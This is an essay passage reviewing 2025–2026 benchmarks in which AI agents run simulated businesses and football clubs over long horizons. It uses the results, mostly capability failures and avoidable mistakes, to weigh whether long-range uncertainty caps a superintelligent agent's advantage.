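Since 2025, researchers have tested AI agents by having them run simulated businesses over long periods. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an early example, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed a vending machine. Its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and failed without any unexpected change in the market. The model treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, did not restock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist and decided to close the business.

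Later models did better, but many still failed. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models $200,000 each to run a start-up for a simulated year. Only three consistently finished with more than that, and the best averaged $1.27 million. Others failed for reasons such as taking on too much work at once.

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put eleven models in charge of a simulated company's finances for 132 months. Revenue and costs varied at random, loans could take up to six months to arrive, and each month the models had to choose between updating the accounts and raising money. The company survived in only 16% of runs. The randomness makes it harder to tell bad luck from bad management, but one small model did much better than a version more than forty times its size, which suggests that at least some failures were avoidable.

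*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company over 500 days, with competitors, economic cycles and customers whose preferences change. Sixteen AI models each had three attempts, starting with $1 million each time. The best attempt, by Claude Fable 5, ended with $12.6 million. A simple program ended with $15.8 million. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted its computing capacity to recent use.

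Barak and Edelman could take this as support, since they expect simple rules to match sophisticated reasoning at long range. However, Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the simple program and reported the best, so it benefited from trial and error that the models did not get. They also estimate that a company could in principle finish with about $2.2 billion, but this is a loose upper bound, and an agent that had to discover its customers' preferences might never get close to it.

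In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer model did beat a simple rule. Five models each managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with demand modelled on real sales records. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,000 yuan, 47% more than the 211,000 earned by a standard stock-control program. The other four models finished with between 92,000 and 148,000.

### Whether the world or the agents caused the failures

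An agent's failure is evidence of a cap on a superintelligence's lead only if a better agent would also have failed. In most of these tests, the evidence suggests that a better agent would have succeeded.

Chen and colleagues used the same random seed for all three attempts by each model, which kept many of the conditions the same. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one attempt with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, probably because of its own choices. The stronger models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead far more accurately than the weaker ones. When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days, no model finished with more money than it started with. Long-range uncertainty can't explain that result, but a company that starts with no customers may be unable to recover its costs in 50 days.

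Luck explains even less of the vending results. When Shi and colleagues ran the stock-control program with different random events, its final wealth varied by only about 1%. The models made plain mistakes. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product it had not sold for a month, with 2,158 already in the warehouse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned only 5 yuan since the previous visit.

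Shi and colleagues estimate that better prices would have earned even the winner, GPT-6.1 Sol, about 30 yuan more per machine per day with the same stock. Over the whole run, that comes to about 109,000 yuan, more than its lead over the stock-control program.

These results can't rule out a low ceiling on strategy in the real world. The vending business makes thousands of small sales, whose random variations largely cancel out, while a real company may depend on one new product. *Business Arena* (2026) describes a tension between making a business simulation realistic and making it easy to evaluate. Simulated markets also lack wars and inventions that their designers never imagined, the kind of events most likely to upset a long-term plan.

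### Twenty seasons of football management

In the longest test, *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 15 models managed a football club for 20 simulated years against clubs run by scripts. Players' true abilities were hidden, and sellers raised the price they would accept after each rejected bid. Six people who had never played the game also took part, for comparison. The score combines trophies, growth in the club's value and the value of its players.

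| Manager | Final score |
|---|---|
| Script that sees players' true abilities and sellers' prices | 95.5 |
| Best model, Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 |
| Best human | 74.6 |
| Second-best human | 60.0 |
| Worst model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.9 |
| Simple script without hidden information | 17.1 |
| The other four humans | −3.8 to 5.4 |

The score is logarithmic, so it understates differences. If the best model and the best human differed only in how much value they added to the club, the 16-point gap would mean the model added about five times as much. If all three parts of the score differed by the same factor, that factor would be about 1.6. The people were beginners who played for 1.5 to 10 hours, so their results are weak evidence of what experienced managers could do.

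On one of the three random seeds, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 17 points after five years to 37 after twenty. Some widening is natural because the score accumulates, but the ranking after five years was also a poor guide to the final one. The more successful models tended to renew contracts early, invest spare cash and stop starting slow projects near the end. None of these habits requires forecasting twenty years ahead, so good management over a long period can produce a growing lead even when long-range forecasts are poor.

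The models also made avoidable mistakes. They typically needed about 30 offers to sign a player, and the best model needed nine, while the script that could see the seller's price needed one. Some of this gap came from missing information, but Wang and colleagues found that the models had not learned the sellers' limits even after hundreds of rejections. In a separate contest, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its notes that it should invest its spare cash, but it ended with about 2.1 billion credits unspent.

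That contest put all 15 models in the same league, where they could outbid one another for players. Ten won the title at least once, and the reigning champion kept it only twice in 19 attempts. Claude Fable 5 won four titles but had the highest overall score, 76 against 62 for the runner-up. In this single run, adaptive rivals made it hard to keep winning season after season, but the best manager still came out ahead over the long term.

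*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had six AI agents trade with one another in a simulated coffee supply chain for 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with GPT-6 Astra close behind. Such a small gap doesn't show that either is near the best possible performance. The margins between top Stratego players were also narrow, yet a machine could play much better than they did.

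None of these results compares an AI working alone with people using AI tools, the comparison Barak and Edelman consider decisive. Wang and colleagues suggest that their football game could test such teams, because it scores people and models in the same way. The human players had some strengths that the models lacked, such as changing a failing policy partway through. If experienced people with AI tools matched the strongest AI over twenty seasons, that would support Barak and Edelman's argument. If they did better by leaving every decision to the AI, the human chief executive would be as unnecessary as the human partner in a human-AI chess team.
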